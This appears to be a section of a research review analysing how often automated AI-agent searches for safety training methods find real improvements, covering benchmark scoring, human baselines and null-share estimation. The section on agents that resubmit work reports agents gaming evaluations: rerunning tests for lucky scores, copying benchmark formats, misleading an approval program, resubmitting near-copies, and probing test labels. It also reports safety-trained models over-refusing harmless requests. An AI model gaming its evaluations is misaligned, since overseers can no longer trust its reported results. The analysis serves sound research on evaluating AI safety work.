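Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, checked a much wider set of papers. Their census, from October 2026, covers 114 studies, including 90 whose authors describe their systems as recursively self-improving. They read each study for the kind of evidence it reports:

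- 90% of the 90 studies report some evaluation beyond the tasks used for development, although the separation is sometimes partial or unclear.
- 60% report results on tasks that played no part in selecting changes.
- 22% run the whole search at least twice and check the results.

In a random sample that a human coded independently, the last two figures were lower (45% and 14%). Up to half of these studies may therefore report scores inflated by selection, and most can't show that their search would work a second time.

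Evidence that a system has become better at improving itself is even rarer. Researchers can test this by giving an earlier and a later version of the improvement procedure the same starting system and budget, then comparing the results. Of the 26 studies that claim a better procedure, 23 make some related comparison, but only 4 make this one.

The census counts what papers report, so it doesn't measure how many of their gains are real. A search run only once may still have found a real improvement, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng didn't rerun any of the systems to check.

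## What automated searches for safety training methods have recorded

Autoresearch and similar searches are meant to make models and agents perform better. AI agents have also searched for training methods that make models safer. The largest record comes from Chen and colleagues, whose agents tried 1,601 methods against ten safety failures.

For each failure, four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five others, all running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, then proposed and tested methods for up to 48 hours, reading one another's results and reusing one another's code. Each method trained an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The rules forbade training on a stronger model's answers, so most methods used answers the small model had written itself.

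### How the scoring worked

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed:

share closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. ("Untrained" means without the new safety training. The models had already been through their developers' usual training.)

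The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method with shares of 50%, 40% and 30% scores 39%. If the last share is 1% instead, the score falls to 13%. If the method leaves that benchmark at or below its starting level, the score is zero. Chen and colleagues chose this rule to favor methods that improve every benchmark.

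Each method also had to pass a capability filter of 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school math problems and 200 prompts that test whether a model follows exact instructions. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. With so few questions, the filter catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The ten methods that Chen and colleagues reported as their best all lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was small enough for the method to pass, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance. By the one-point threshold from the earlier examples, most of these methods probably harmed instruction following while reducing a safety failure. The first version of the paper says the methods preserve general capability, while a retitled version, *Automated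 Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says "largely preserving".

### Which results held up

Chen and colleagues used two further tests to check whether the methods worked beyond the benchmarks the agents were working on. One used a benchmark for each failure that was hidden from the agents. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page, the hidden benchmark tested a model that uses software tools, which none of the visible benchmarks did.

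The other test was Petri, an open-source auditing tool. An auditor model invents scenarios meant to bring out the failure and talks to the target model for one, three or five turns. A judge model then rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no effect, this would happen about one time in a thousand. For the remaining tests, Chen and colleagues took the top three methods for each failure and picked the one with the best hidden-benchmark score. These ten methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, some from a different developer. In the Petri audits, they beat the untrained model on almost every failure at almost every conversation length. The audits are the cleanest evidence because nobody used them to choose the methods.

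The sizes of the gains are less certain, since each winner is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The benchmarks average about 200 questions each, so if the untrained model starts at 50%, chance moves one benchmark's result by about 7% of the gap and the average of three benchmarks by about 4%. The best of 150 equally good methods would then appear about 11 percentage points better than it is. The real methods differed in quality, so the inflation is probably smaller. It could still account for a good part of the 26% of the gap that the best sycophancy method closed, but not for most of the 82% on deception. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, several repeats of the deception search averaged 85%.

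Repeated searches don't always produce similar results. In their sycophancy experiments, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' setup, such as their shared forum, and the final scores differed by six to nine points. They note that repeating a search under the same conditions changed the result by more than that.

### How many of all the methods worked

These results cover only the winning methods, and calculating a base rate requires counting the failures too. Chen and colleagues plot every method's score but don't report how many scored above zero. Their appendices do give counts for three related sets of searches.

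In the first set, three teams worked on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), and each team saw only one benchmark. In the other two, twelve agents spent a week improving a much larger model, with 32 or 72 billion parameters, on ten safety measures at once. Both searches used Petri audits for scoring and also checked for incoherent answers, signs that the model had detected it was being tested, and refusals of harmless requests.

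| Search | Methods scored | Passed every check | Improved all ten measures | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, one benchmark per team | 453 | 405 (89%) | not applicable | not applicable |
| Ten measures, 32 billion parameters | 340 | 267 (79%) | 116 (34%) | 43 to 116 (13–34%) |
| Ten measures, 72 billion parameters | 227 | 137 (60%) | 141 (62%) | 51 to 137 (22–60%) |

The last column follows from the others. On the 32-billion-parameter model, for example, 73 methods failed a check, so at least 43 of the 116 that improved everything must have passed.

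In the main study, a method had to improve only three to five benchmarks to score above zero, so a larger share probably did. But some methods must have failed the filter, and the jailbreak teams' 89% is a reasonable guess at the upper limit. So probably between a third and nine tenths of the 1,601 methods, or roughly 550 to 1,400, passed the filter and scored above zero. The share must also have varied a lot between failures. The agents had a valid score above zero almost immediately on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but took 6.7 hours to get one on social bias.

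Few of these positive scores can come from methods that do nothing. A method with no effect on any benchmark has about an even chance of landing above the starting level on each one, so it scores above zero one time in 8 with three benchmarks and one time in 32 with five. Even if all 1,601 methods had been nulls, only about 50 to 200 would have scored above zero. (An unluckily low measurement of the untrained model would raise these numbers.)

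The counts for single measures also limit how many methods can have had no effect at all, and this limit varies widely between measures. A method with no effect on a measure will appear to make it worse about half the time. On the 32-billion-parameter model, only 6 of the 340 methods made the model worse at admitting uncertainty, so at most about 12 had no effect on that measure. But 135 made it more willing to help with harmful tasks, so as many as 270 may have had no effect on that one. These counts can't separate effects too small to matter from larger ones.

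#### What a check can change

The checks also determined which methods counted as successes. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method got 48.0 but was rejected because the model had started refusing harmless requests. The best method that passed scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 failed the refusal check. Without this check, the agents would have reported gains more than twice as large, and the winning model would have been less helpful.

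On the 72-billion-parameter model, the winner met the limit on refusals by only 0.001 on a ten-point scale, so its pass could have been luck.

### Why a score of zero isn't a null result

Chen and colleagues record a zero when at least one benchmark fails to improve or the method fails the capability filter. A method that fails the filter may have made the model much safer while damaging its other abilities. A method with a zero is therefore not necessarily a true null, meaning one whose effect is too small to matter.

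In one of their experiments, a team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On the two other visible benchmarks for this failure, the method widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other, so it would have scored zero under the normal rule. On the hidden benchmark, it closed 69.4%. Chen and colleagues say the method didn't generalize reliably. That is fair, but it had large effects on two of the four benchmarks, and a log that recorded only the zero would make it look useless.

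In another experiment, where the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, their best method closed 37% of the gap on one sycophancy benchmark but only 1.1% on another, for an overall score of 4.5%. A slightly worse result on the second benchmark, which could have happened by chance, would have reduced the overall score to zero.

Positive scores can be misleading too. For each of two failures, Chen and colleagues selected four methods by rank from those that passed the filter and scored above zero, then ran 100 Petri audits of each method.

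| Method | Deception audit (lower is safer) | Prompt injection audit (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The lowest-ranked deception method made the model significantly more deceptive than no training did. The method at the 10th percentile was only half a point better than the untrained model, which is hard to distinguish from noise. The methods near the middle clearly improved on the untrained model. If the methods ranked above them are about as good, at least half of the positive scores for these two failures reflect real improvements. The audit covered only eight methods, but it is the closest the study comes to retesting ordinary methods instead of winners.

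### The human ideas

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in the field, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea. They submitted 30 ideas, and Chen and colleagues trained a model with each one using three random seeds.

| Failure | Best agent method | Human ideas | Best human results |
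|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 82% | 6 | 68% and 51%, one of which failed the filter |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 7 | 10% |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 4 | 12% |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 3 | 15% and 2%, one of which failed the filter |
| Power seeking | 41% | 1 | 23%, but failed the filter |
| Reward hacking | 96% | 5 | 0% |
| Social bias | 60% | 4 | 0% |

Only four of the seven failures had a human idea that passed the filter and scored above zero, so there were at least four such ideas. There were at most 18, because all nine ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero and three others failed the filter. The number is probably no more than 14, because four of the six deception ideas probably scored about zero. Anthropic reports that those six ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, and the two best would account for almost all of that.

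Between 13% and 60% of the human ideas therefore succeeded by this standard. The agents' methods may have done better, but most of them were revisions of methods that had already scored well. The human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, and a single benchmark could reduce an idea's score to zero, so a low success rate doesn't show that most of their ideas had no effect.

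The same difference makes the comparison between agents and humans uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents had about 150 tries at each failure, and their best score was compared with the scores of a handful of untuned human ideas. Anthropic's chart for deception is even more uneven, because it compares the agents' best method (85%, averaged over several searches) with the average human idea (20%). If the filter is ignored, the agents' best method scores 82% and the best human idea scores 68%.

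In a fairer test, Chen and colleagues started 30 new searches from one human idea each and ran 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups ended with similar scores. This shows only that the human ideas were no better as starting points than what the agents found for themselves. It doesn't show that the ideas were bad, because the agents could abandon them after giving them a fair try.

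### How an untrained baseline inflates the success count

An untrained model is easy to improve on, and Chen and colleagues also deliberately chose models with plenty of room to improve. Almost any sensible method should help in that situation, as all eight preference-training methods did in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests.

The improvements measured in the audits depended heavily on the baseline. The winning methods improved the deception rating by 1.8 points and the prompt injection rating by 6.6 compared with the untrained model. Compared with a method from the middle of the leaderboard, the winner was 0.3 points worse on deception, which is well within the noise, and 0.4 points better on prompt injection. Even the winner of a 150-method search might therefore count as a null result if the baseline is an ordinary competing method.

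Chen and colleagues offer three explanations for this pattern. Above a certain score, the benchmarks may no longer measure anything the audit can detect. Small models trained for 30 minutes may have reached their limit. Or the gains may continue, but too slowly to show up in an audit of eight methods. In all three cases, most of the benefit comes from applying a standard treatment reasonably well.

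The agents mostly used standard techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an approach from 2023. For power seeking, 95% used DPO or something similar. Over time, the agents added more components to these recipes, and the scores rose. But among methods from the same stage of a search, the more complex ones scored little better, and sometimes worse. Many of the added components may therefore have done nothing. A tuned version of the original recipe would have been a good baseline for testing this.

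Chen and colleagues had the agents work on sycophancy again, this time allowing only methods that a judge model rated as sufficiently novel. The best score rose from 23% to 34%, but in the Petri audits the new winner was less safe than the old one and only slightly better than the untrained model.

#### The comparison with a released model

In one comparison, Chen and colleagues used a strong baseline, the released version of Claude Opus 4.8. They had Claude Sonnet 5 search for training data that would fix all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model.

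The winning method therefore did much better than the early version but seven points worse than the released one, which is still impressive for about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet 5 chose the winner using the same kind of audit that measured the result, which probably inflated its score, and the ten failures are only part of what Anthropic's own training has to cover.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

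An earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), used a tougher baseline. In it, agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

The task was to judge which of two chat replies is better. A model with 0.5 billion parameters supplied the labels, which contained many mistakes, and the agents had to find the best way to train a 4-billion-parameter model on them. The score was the performance gap recovered:

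gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

A student no better than its teacher scores 0, and one as good as a student trained on correct labels scores 1.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. Because the human baseline was tuned, this is better evidence of a real advance than a gain over an untrained model, although the budgets were very different.

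The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set was effectively a validation set. One agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Others changed their answer to a single question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict.

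Transfer to new tasks is therefore the more informative test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports transfer results for two of the best methods. The researchers could re-tune the settings for each new task but could not change the methods.

| Method | Chat (original task) | Checking math answers | Checking code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | not stated | 0.75 | below 0 |

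The best method's 0.47 on code was still about twice what the tuned human baseline achieved. The second method relied on the strong model's ability without training, which was much lower for code than for math. An intervention can therefore be a real improvement on two tasks and harmful on a third.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that it recovered 0.78 of the gap on the original task, less than several others. They suspect that they extracted the model's own judgments poorly, since they only had it choose between "A" and "B" without reasoning first. The trial shows that a very large gain on small models may become undetectable on a large one, though a single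 trial can't show that the method does nothing on large models.

The study can't provide a base rate, because it describes in detail the methods that worked and doesn't count the rest. Wen, Qiu and colleagues remark that many ideas that sounded principled did not work. The search went much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance than when the agents developed ideas as they went.

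### A3 and the cost of borrowed settings

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a system that automates a narrower task. The system starts from one example of bad behavior, generates similar requests along with harmless lookalikes, and trains the model to treat each kind correctly. It then adjusts the training settings and the mix of data across 30 rounds. These rounds are closer to tuning trials for one method than to 30 separate interventions, so they provide little evidence about how often new ideas work.

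The gains look solid. A 7-billion-parameter model's failure rate on a published sycophancy benchmark fell from 68% to 42%, with an error of about 2.5 points on each figure. Its score on a political neutrality benchmark rose from 46% to 70%, and its scores on two tests of general ability barely changed.

The comparisons with rival methods are weaker, because A3 got 30 rounds of adjustment and its rivals got far fewer. One rival mixed the same generated data at random in five proportions, with hand-picked settings. Another used published sycophancy data from 2023, with settings carried over from the other experiments, and made sycophancy worse. The work that produced that data also inspired almost all the sycophancy methods in Chen and colleagues' study, and those methods did reduce sycophancy. The failure may therefore be due to the borrowed settings, the difference in data or the different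 model, so it isn't good evidence that the older approach has no effect.

When Zhang and colleagues applied the random-mixing settings from the first model to a second, Llama 3.1 8B, its score on a hard knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this drop by filling 85% of the training data with ordinary examples, but it reduced sycophantic answers by only a little over two percentage points. A sweep with one fixed recipe would have recorded the same basic idea as a clear success on the first model and as seriously harmful on the second.

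### Agents that resubmit the same work

Chen and colleagues used a monitoring model to look for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran the evaluation on the same model to get a higher score by chance, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts copied the format of a benchmark, and eight tried to mislead the program that approved new methods. Some attempts did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well.

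The research organization Arcadia Impact saw this behavior dominate an entire search. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three searches in which four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard. In one, the agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among safety researchers. Language models scored the posts, but the scores were very noisy, with the same text getting 5.75 once and 3.0 another time.

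The agents worked this out almost immediately and began submitting the same text repeatedly. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers told the agents to try something new, changed the scoring weights and offered a draft of their own, but each time the agents soon went back to resubmitting. The same thing happened in a second search with a different model. The researchers suspect that asking for evidence on only one side of the question may have encouraged the gaming.

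In a search for ways to teach a model new concepts, scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought that all the agents had done valuable work. But one agent had concluded that the differences between its best results were mostly noise, and had submitted more than ten near-copies of the same configuration to get more chances at a high score. It explained this openly when questioned. A monitor that looks only for exact repeats would have missed these near-copies.

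In the most useful of the three searches, the score accidentally reached its maximum right away. The agents could no longer improve their leaderboard score, so they designed harder tests for themselves and found a way to give a model a hidden behavior that survives later training. A repeat of that search went similarly.

An identical resubmission changes nothing, so it is a null, with a true effect of exactly zero. If a sweep's log counts every submission as a new intervention, resubmissions raise both the number of interventions and the share of nulls, and the copy that scores highest by chance may appear to be an improvement. Scoring each distinct method several times and ranking by the average would remove most of the incentive to resubmit.

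Even honest submissions aren't independent trials. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that agents' outputs may be more correlated than human researchers' because the agents share weights, training data and training processes. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents also built on one another's code. Nearly all of their 216 sycophancy methods were variations on one technique, so their success rate mostly reflects how well that technique works and is a poor guide to how often a new idea would work.

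## Estimating the share of true nulls in a safety sweep

None of these safety searches retested a random sample of the methods it tried, so the share of true nulls has to be estimated indirectly. One way is to use the share of improvements claimed in published work that still beat the baseline when retested. Another is to use the distribution of p-values within a sweep. Both estimates depend heavily on assumptions that are hard to check.

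### Working backward from published methods

A survival share isn't a base rate, because it covers only methods that had already passed their inventors' own tests.

The earlier formula for the genuine share of winners connects the two. Solved for the base rate, and written in odds (a share divided by one minus that share), it becomes

base-rate odds = survival odds × false positive rate / power

where the false positive rate and power are those of the inventors' own test.

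Suppose 2 of 19 published claims survive, so the odds of survival are 2 to 17. If the inventors' tests had a 5% false positive rate and 50% power, the odds that an idea they tried was real are a tenth of that, so about 1% of their ideas were real. But inventors who tune their own method much harder than the baseline may see a gain from half of the ideas that don't work. With a 50% false positive rate and 80% power, the same 2 of 19 implies that about 7% of the ideas were real.

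Almost all of this gap comes from the false positive rate. Raising it from 5% to 50% multiplies the implied odds that an idea is real by ten, while raising power from 50% to 80% reduces them by only about a third. Sloppier tests imply a higher base rate because a strict test removes most nulls before publication. If most published claims are still false after a strict test, the inventors must have started with a very large share of bad ideas. If nulls pass as easily as real improvements, the test leaves the proportions unchanged, and the base rate equals the survival share of 11%.

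A sample of 19 is also small. The 95% confidence interval for a survival share of 2 in 19 runs from about 1% to 33%. This uncertainty alone widens the 1% estimate to 0.1–5% and the 7% estimate to 1–24%.

#### Errors in the retest

The retest makes mistakes too. Ingre and Nilsonne (2018), in *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research*, allow for this when they work backward from a project that repeated 97 psychology findings. Rearranged, their equation for replication gives

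genuine share of claims = (survival share − retest's false positive rate) / (retest's power − retest's false positive rate)

In the psychology project, 36% of the findings replicated. One replication rate can't determine both the base rate and the power, so estimating the base rate requires assuming a value for the power. The base rate is about 5% if the original studies and the repeats all had 75% power, and about 19% if they all had 50%. Ingre and Nilsonne also allowed power to vary between studies, and settled on 5–20% as a plausible range. A base rate below about 2.5% would have required the original studies to have power above 100%, which is impossible.

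These figures assume that the original studies had a 5% false positive rate. If psychologists tried several analyses until one gave a significant result, the false positive rate was higher, and so was the base rate.

A weak retest can matter just as much in machine learning. The figure of 2 in 19 is also the share of Transformer changes that passed Zhao and colleagues' Bonferroni correction, which required a gain of about three standard deviations. A change that truly adds half a point would pass that test only about 27% of the time. If all genuine improvements were that size, 2 passes in 19 would mean about 38% of the claims were genuine. The base-rate estimates would then rise from 1% to 6%, and from 7% to 28%.

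#### Failing a retest doesn't make a method a null

A method can fail a retest because it has no effect, because it does harm, or because the retest was too weak to detect a real gain. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project* (Etz and Vandekerckhove, 2016) reanalyzed 72 of the psychology studies with a statistical method that can also measure evidence for the absence of an effect. None of the repeats gave strong evidence of a null. In 64% of cases, neither the original study nor the repeat gave strong evidence either way.

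A base rate of 1% therefore means that 99% of the ideas were not real improvements, but some of those may have been harmful rather than null. In the retest of metric-learning losses on bird images, for example, most of the failed methods were harmful.

### Storey's estimator

The statistician John Storey developed a way to estimate the share of nulls from the p-values of many tests, without deciding which individual results are real. If an intervention has exactly no effect, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Real effects mostly give p-values near 0. The p-values above some cut-off, λ, therefore come mainly from nulls, and a fraction 1 − λ of all nulls should lie there. With m tests in total,

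estimated null share = (number of p-values above λ) / (m × (1 − λ))

Suppose 300 of 1,000 p-values are above 0.5. About half of all true nulls should have p-values above 0.5, so about 600 of the tests, or 60%, are true nulls.

The table applies this to the 19 z-scores of Zhao and colleagues. The last column uses the t distribution because the noise estimate comes from only three baseline runs.

| Cut-off | p-values above it (normal curve) | Estimated null share (normal curve) | Estimated null share (t distribution) |
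|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates range from zero to more than half. *Estimating the Proportion of True Null Hypotheses for Multiple Comparisons* describes the trade-off behind this range. A low cut-off includes many real effects in the count of nulls, so the estimate is too high. A high cut-off avoids most of this error but leaves few p-values to count, so the estimate is noisy.

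With 19 tests, no cut-off works well. At 0.5, the estimate depends on one p-value, GeGLU's, and one more p-value above the cut-off would double it. Even if six of the 19 changes were exact nulls, at most one of their p-values would exceed 0.5 about 11% of the time. An estimate of 0.11 is therefore compatible with a true share of almost a third.

Brinster, Köttgen and colleagues (2018), in *Control procedures and estimators of the false discovery rate*, simulated sets of 4 to 1,000 tests with known shares of nulls. The estimated share was biased when there were few tests, and they advise against relying on it unless the number of tests is large. They also applied the methods to 57 genetic variants that had looked promising in one set of studies, using data from a second set. Storey's method declared all 57 significant, including one whose effect had changed direction and which no other method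 declared significant.

#### One baseline for every test

The formula also assumes that the p-values are at least nearly independent. The 19 z-scores aren't, because each one compares a change with the same three baseline runs. The average of those runs has a standard error of about 0.12 points. If the true baseline is 0.12 points higher than that average, every z-score is too high by about 0.6. Correcting for this puts five p-values above 0.5 instead of one and raises the estimated null share from 0.11 to 0.53.

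Testing more changes against the same three runs wouldn't reduce this error. More baseline runs would.

#### Few exact nulls and few improvements

An estimate of 0.11 suggests that most of the changes had an effect, but not that most of them helped. The p-values are two-sided, so a harmful change gets a small p-value just as a helpful one does. Five of the 19 changes were significantly harmful even after the Bonferroni correction used by Zhao and colleagues.

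Storey's method also counts only effects of exactly zero as null, whereas a true null includes any effect too small to matter. With the one-point threshold from the earlier examples, the measured scores give no improvements, four harmful changes and 15 nulls, a null share of 79%. The same 19 results give a share of 11% or 79%, depending mainly on whether a half-point gain counts as an effect, so anyone quoting a null share needs to state the threshold.

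#### The same method in a safety sweep

A large sweep reduces the random error that comes from having few tests. If 1,600 tests were independent and half were nulls, chance would rarely move the estimate by more than four percentage points. The methods in a sweep aren't independent, though, because many are similar and all the methods for one safety failure share one measurement of the untrained model.

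Chen and colleagues don't list p-values for their 1,601 methods, but their two large searches on ten safety measures at once allow a rough version of the calculation. With one-sided p-values and a cut-off of 0.5, Storey's formula estimates the number of true nulls as twice the number of methods that scored worse than the untrained model.

| Model | Measure | Methods that scored worse | Estimated share with no effect |
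|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | Admitting uncertainty | 6 of 340 | 4% |
| 32 billion parameters | Refusing harmful help | 135 of 340 | 79% |
| 72 billion parameters | Avoiding harassment and hate | 1 of 227 | 1% |
| 72 billion parameters | Refusing harmful help | 51 of 227 | 45% |

These estimates are probably too high, since they count methods that really made the model worse as nulls. The measures are also the extremes of the ten, and most of the others lie between them. Because the estimates vary so widely between measures, a safety sweep has no single share of true nulls.

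### Reasons to expect many nulls

Ideas that are cheap to test get less scrutiny. A researcher who will spend weeks on an idea usually discards the unpromising ones first. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour, so there was little reason to be selective about the agents' ideas. Some filtering still happened. In the jailbreak experiments where each team saw one benchmark, the agents trained and scored only 453 of the 1,188 methods they proposed. The share of nulls among the other 735 is unknown, and the share estimated for a sweep will depend on whether every proposal counts as an intervention or only the trained models do.

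Agents also tend to repeat themselves. In its earlier study of weak-to-strong supervision, Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point so that they wouldn't pursue nearly identical ideas. Chen and colleagues tried something similar on jailbreaks, giving each of a team's five agents a different human idea. They sorted the resulting methods into eight families and measured how evenly the teams used them. These teams started out with more varied methods than other teams, equivalent to using about four families equally, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, every kind of team was down to the equivalent of 1.3 families.

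A small variation on a method that works will still beat the untrained model, but its effect may be close to zero when compared with the original method.

The room for improvement shrinks as well. Across the ten main searches, the best score reached an average of about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the search. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents submitted 112 more methods after the eventual winner, and none replaced it. Some may have scored higher but been rejected, because the checks on side effects ruled out a dozen of the highest-scoring methods in that search.

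Noisy scoring is a weaker argument because it doesn't turn a good method into a null, though it can stop a search from building on its good methods. When Zeng and colleagues tested 100 agent skills, the score from a single attempt had a correlation of only 0.05 with a skill's estimated true quality. A search guided by such scores keeps modifying whichever version scored well by luck, so its later ideas may be no better than its first ones. Chen and colleagues' scores were much more reliable because each came from several benchmarks.

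### Reasons to expect few nulls

Most safety methods train the model directly on the behavior that the benchmark measures. Training a model to disagree with mistaken users, for example, should almost certainly change its sycophancy score, whereas a new attention mechanism might not help a model answer science questions. Chen and colleagues strengthened this connection by telling the agents which benchmarks the study would use, how the model currently scored and what kind of change would raise each score, although the agents never saw the test questions.

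The untrained comparison model also helps. Chen and colleagues considered a model for a given failure only if it scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark, then picked the eligible model with the most room to improve.

Even weak methods can have large effects in such a setting. In one sycophancy search, the agents could use only ordinary fine-tuning on unmodified public data. The best method still closed 41% of the gap on one benchmark, but only 1.5% on another. In the week-long search on the 32-billion-parameter model, the agents reached half of the eventual best score within two hours.

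The success counts point the same way. If the power and the false positive rate are known, the share of methods that pass gives the base rate directly:

base rate = (share that pass − false positive rate) / (power − false positive rate)

Chen and colleagues' main searches probably had a pass rate of at least a third. With 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, a pass rate of one third implies a base rate of real improvements of about 38%. Even with perfect power and a false positive rate of 12.5%, the rate for a method with no effect on three benchmarks, the base rate would be about 24%. These figures include gains too small to matter.

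The two sets of arguments disagree largely because they use different baselines. Direct training and a weak comparison model help many new methods beat a baseline with no training, but few beat the current best method because of copying and the shrinking room for improvement. In a sweep like Chen and colleagues', nulls are probably a minority on the measures the agents were trying to improve. If the baseline were a tuned version of the best existing method, nulls could easily be the majority.

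Agents can also search more widely when required to. Chen and colleagues ran a search that allowed only methods a judge model rated as surprising. For power seeking, the winning method was far safer in audits than the winner of the ordinary search, but the same rule backfired for sycophancy.

### The share that does harm

The shares of improvements, nulls and harmful interventions add up to 100%, so the null share also depends on the harmful share. In other settings, the harmful share has often been between a fifth and a third. Four of Zhao and colleagues' 19 changes lost more than a point, about 30% of Zeng and colleagues' skills were worse than no skill, and about a third of Microsoft's website ideas hurt the metric they were supposed to improve.

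In Chen and colleagues' two searches on larger models, a similar or larger share of methods failed a check (21% and 40%). On the 72-billion-parameter model, 84 of the 90 rejected methods made the model refuse too many harmless requests, and 24 made it worse at school math.

The methods that harmed the model's usefulness often had the highest safety scores. In the team that saw only the jailbreak benchmark HarmBench, methods that failed the refusal check closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. On another benchmark, StrongREJECT, the figures were 95% and 43%. In the worst case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%.

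### Three possible sweeps

The table shows the expected results of a sweep of 1,600 interventions at three base rates, with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. The false discovery proportion is the share of reported winners that aren't real. The last column assumes that 20% of the interventions are harmful and never pass the test, which leaves fewer nulls to produce false winners.

| Base rate | Genuine improvements | Real winners | False winners | False discovery proportion | If 20% do harm |
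|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 32 | 26 | 78 | 75% | 71% |
| 10% | 160 | 128 | 72 | 36% | 30% |
| 40% | 640 | 512 | 48 | 9% | 6% |

A base rate of 2% might fit a search for new ideas that beat a baseline experts have already tuned, such as the Prime Intellect session, in which no new idea beat the baseline.

The 10% row is a reasonable guess for a safety sweep that compares each method with the best existing one and tunes both equally well. In well-optimized products such as search engines, 10–20% of ideas succeed. No one has run such a sweep on a large scale, so the guess could be far off in either direction.

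Chen and colleagues' main study most resembles the 40% row, since few of its positive scores can come from methods that do nothing.

The number of false winners falls only from 78 to 48 between the rows, so the false discovery proportion drops mainly because the number of real winners grows twentyfold. If a sweep with this test reports about 100 winners out of 1,600, most are probably false, but most are probably real if it reports 500. This holds only if the test's actual false positive rate is 5%.

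### When a real gain isn't a gain in safety

All these estimates concern the effect on a chosen metric. In the three jailbreak teams that each saw one benchmark, a typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on that benchmark. Chen and colleagues tested each team's winner on three other refusal benchmarks. For each winner, one score rose and two fell, and the average change was no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original gains would probably recur with new seeds, so they count as real improvements on the metric, but the methods did little for resistance to jailbreaks in general.

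Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this problem is built into safety research. Nobody can safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to cause serious harm, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the system they care about. People are often bad at such judgments, and they may discover a mistake only after a dangerous system is in use.

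They expect the errors in AI-generated research to be especially hard to find. Training an agent on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to check for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Picking the best of 1,600 methods could also select for hidden errors, because exploiting a blind spot in the benchmark raises a method's score.

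Bowkis and colleagues also warn against treating related results as independent evidence. Suppose each of ten winning methods has a 20% chance of failing to make a model safer in practice. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten million, but if all ten rely on the same flawed benchmark, it could be as high as 20%.

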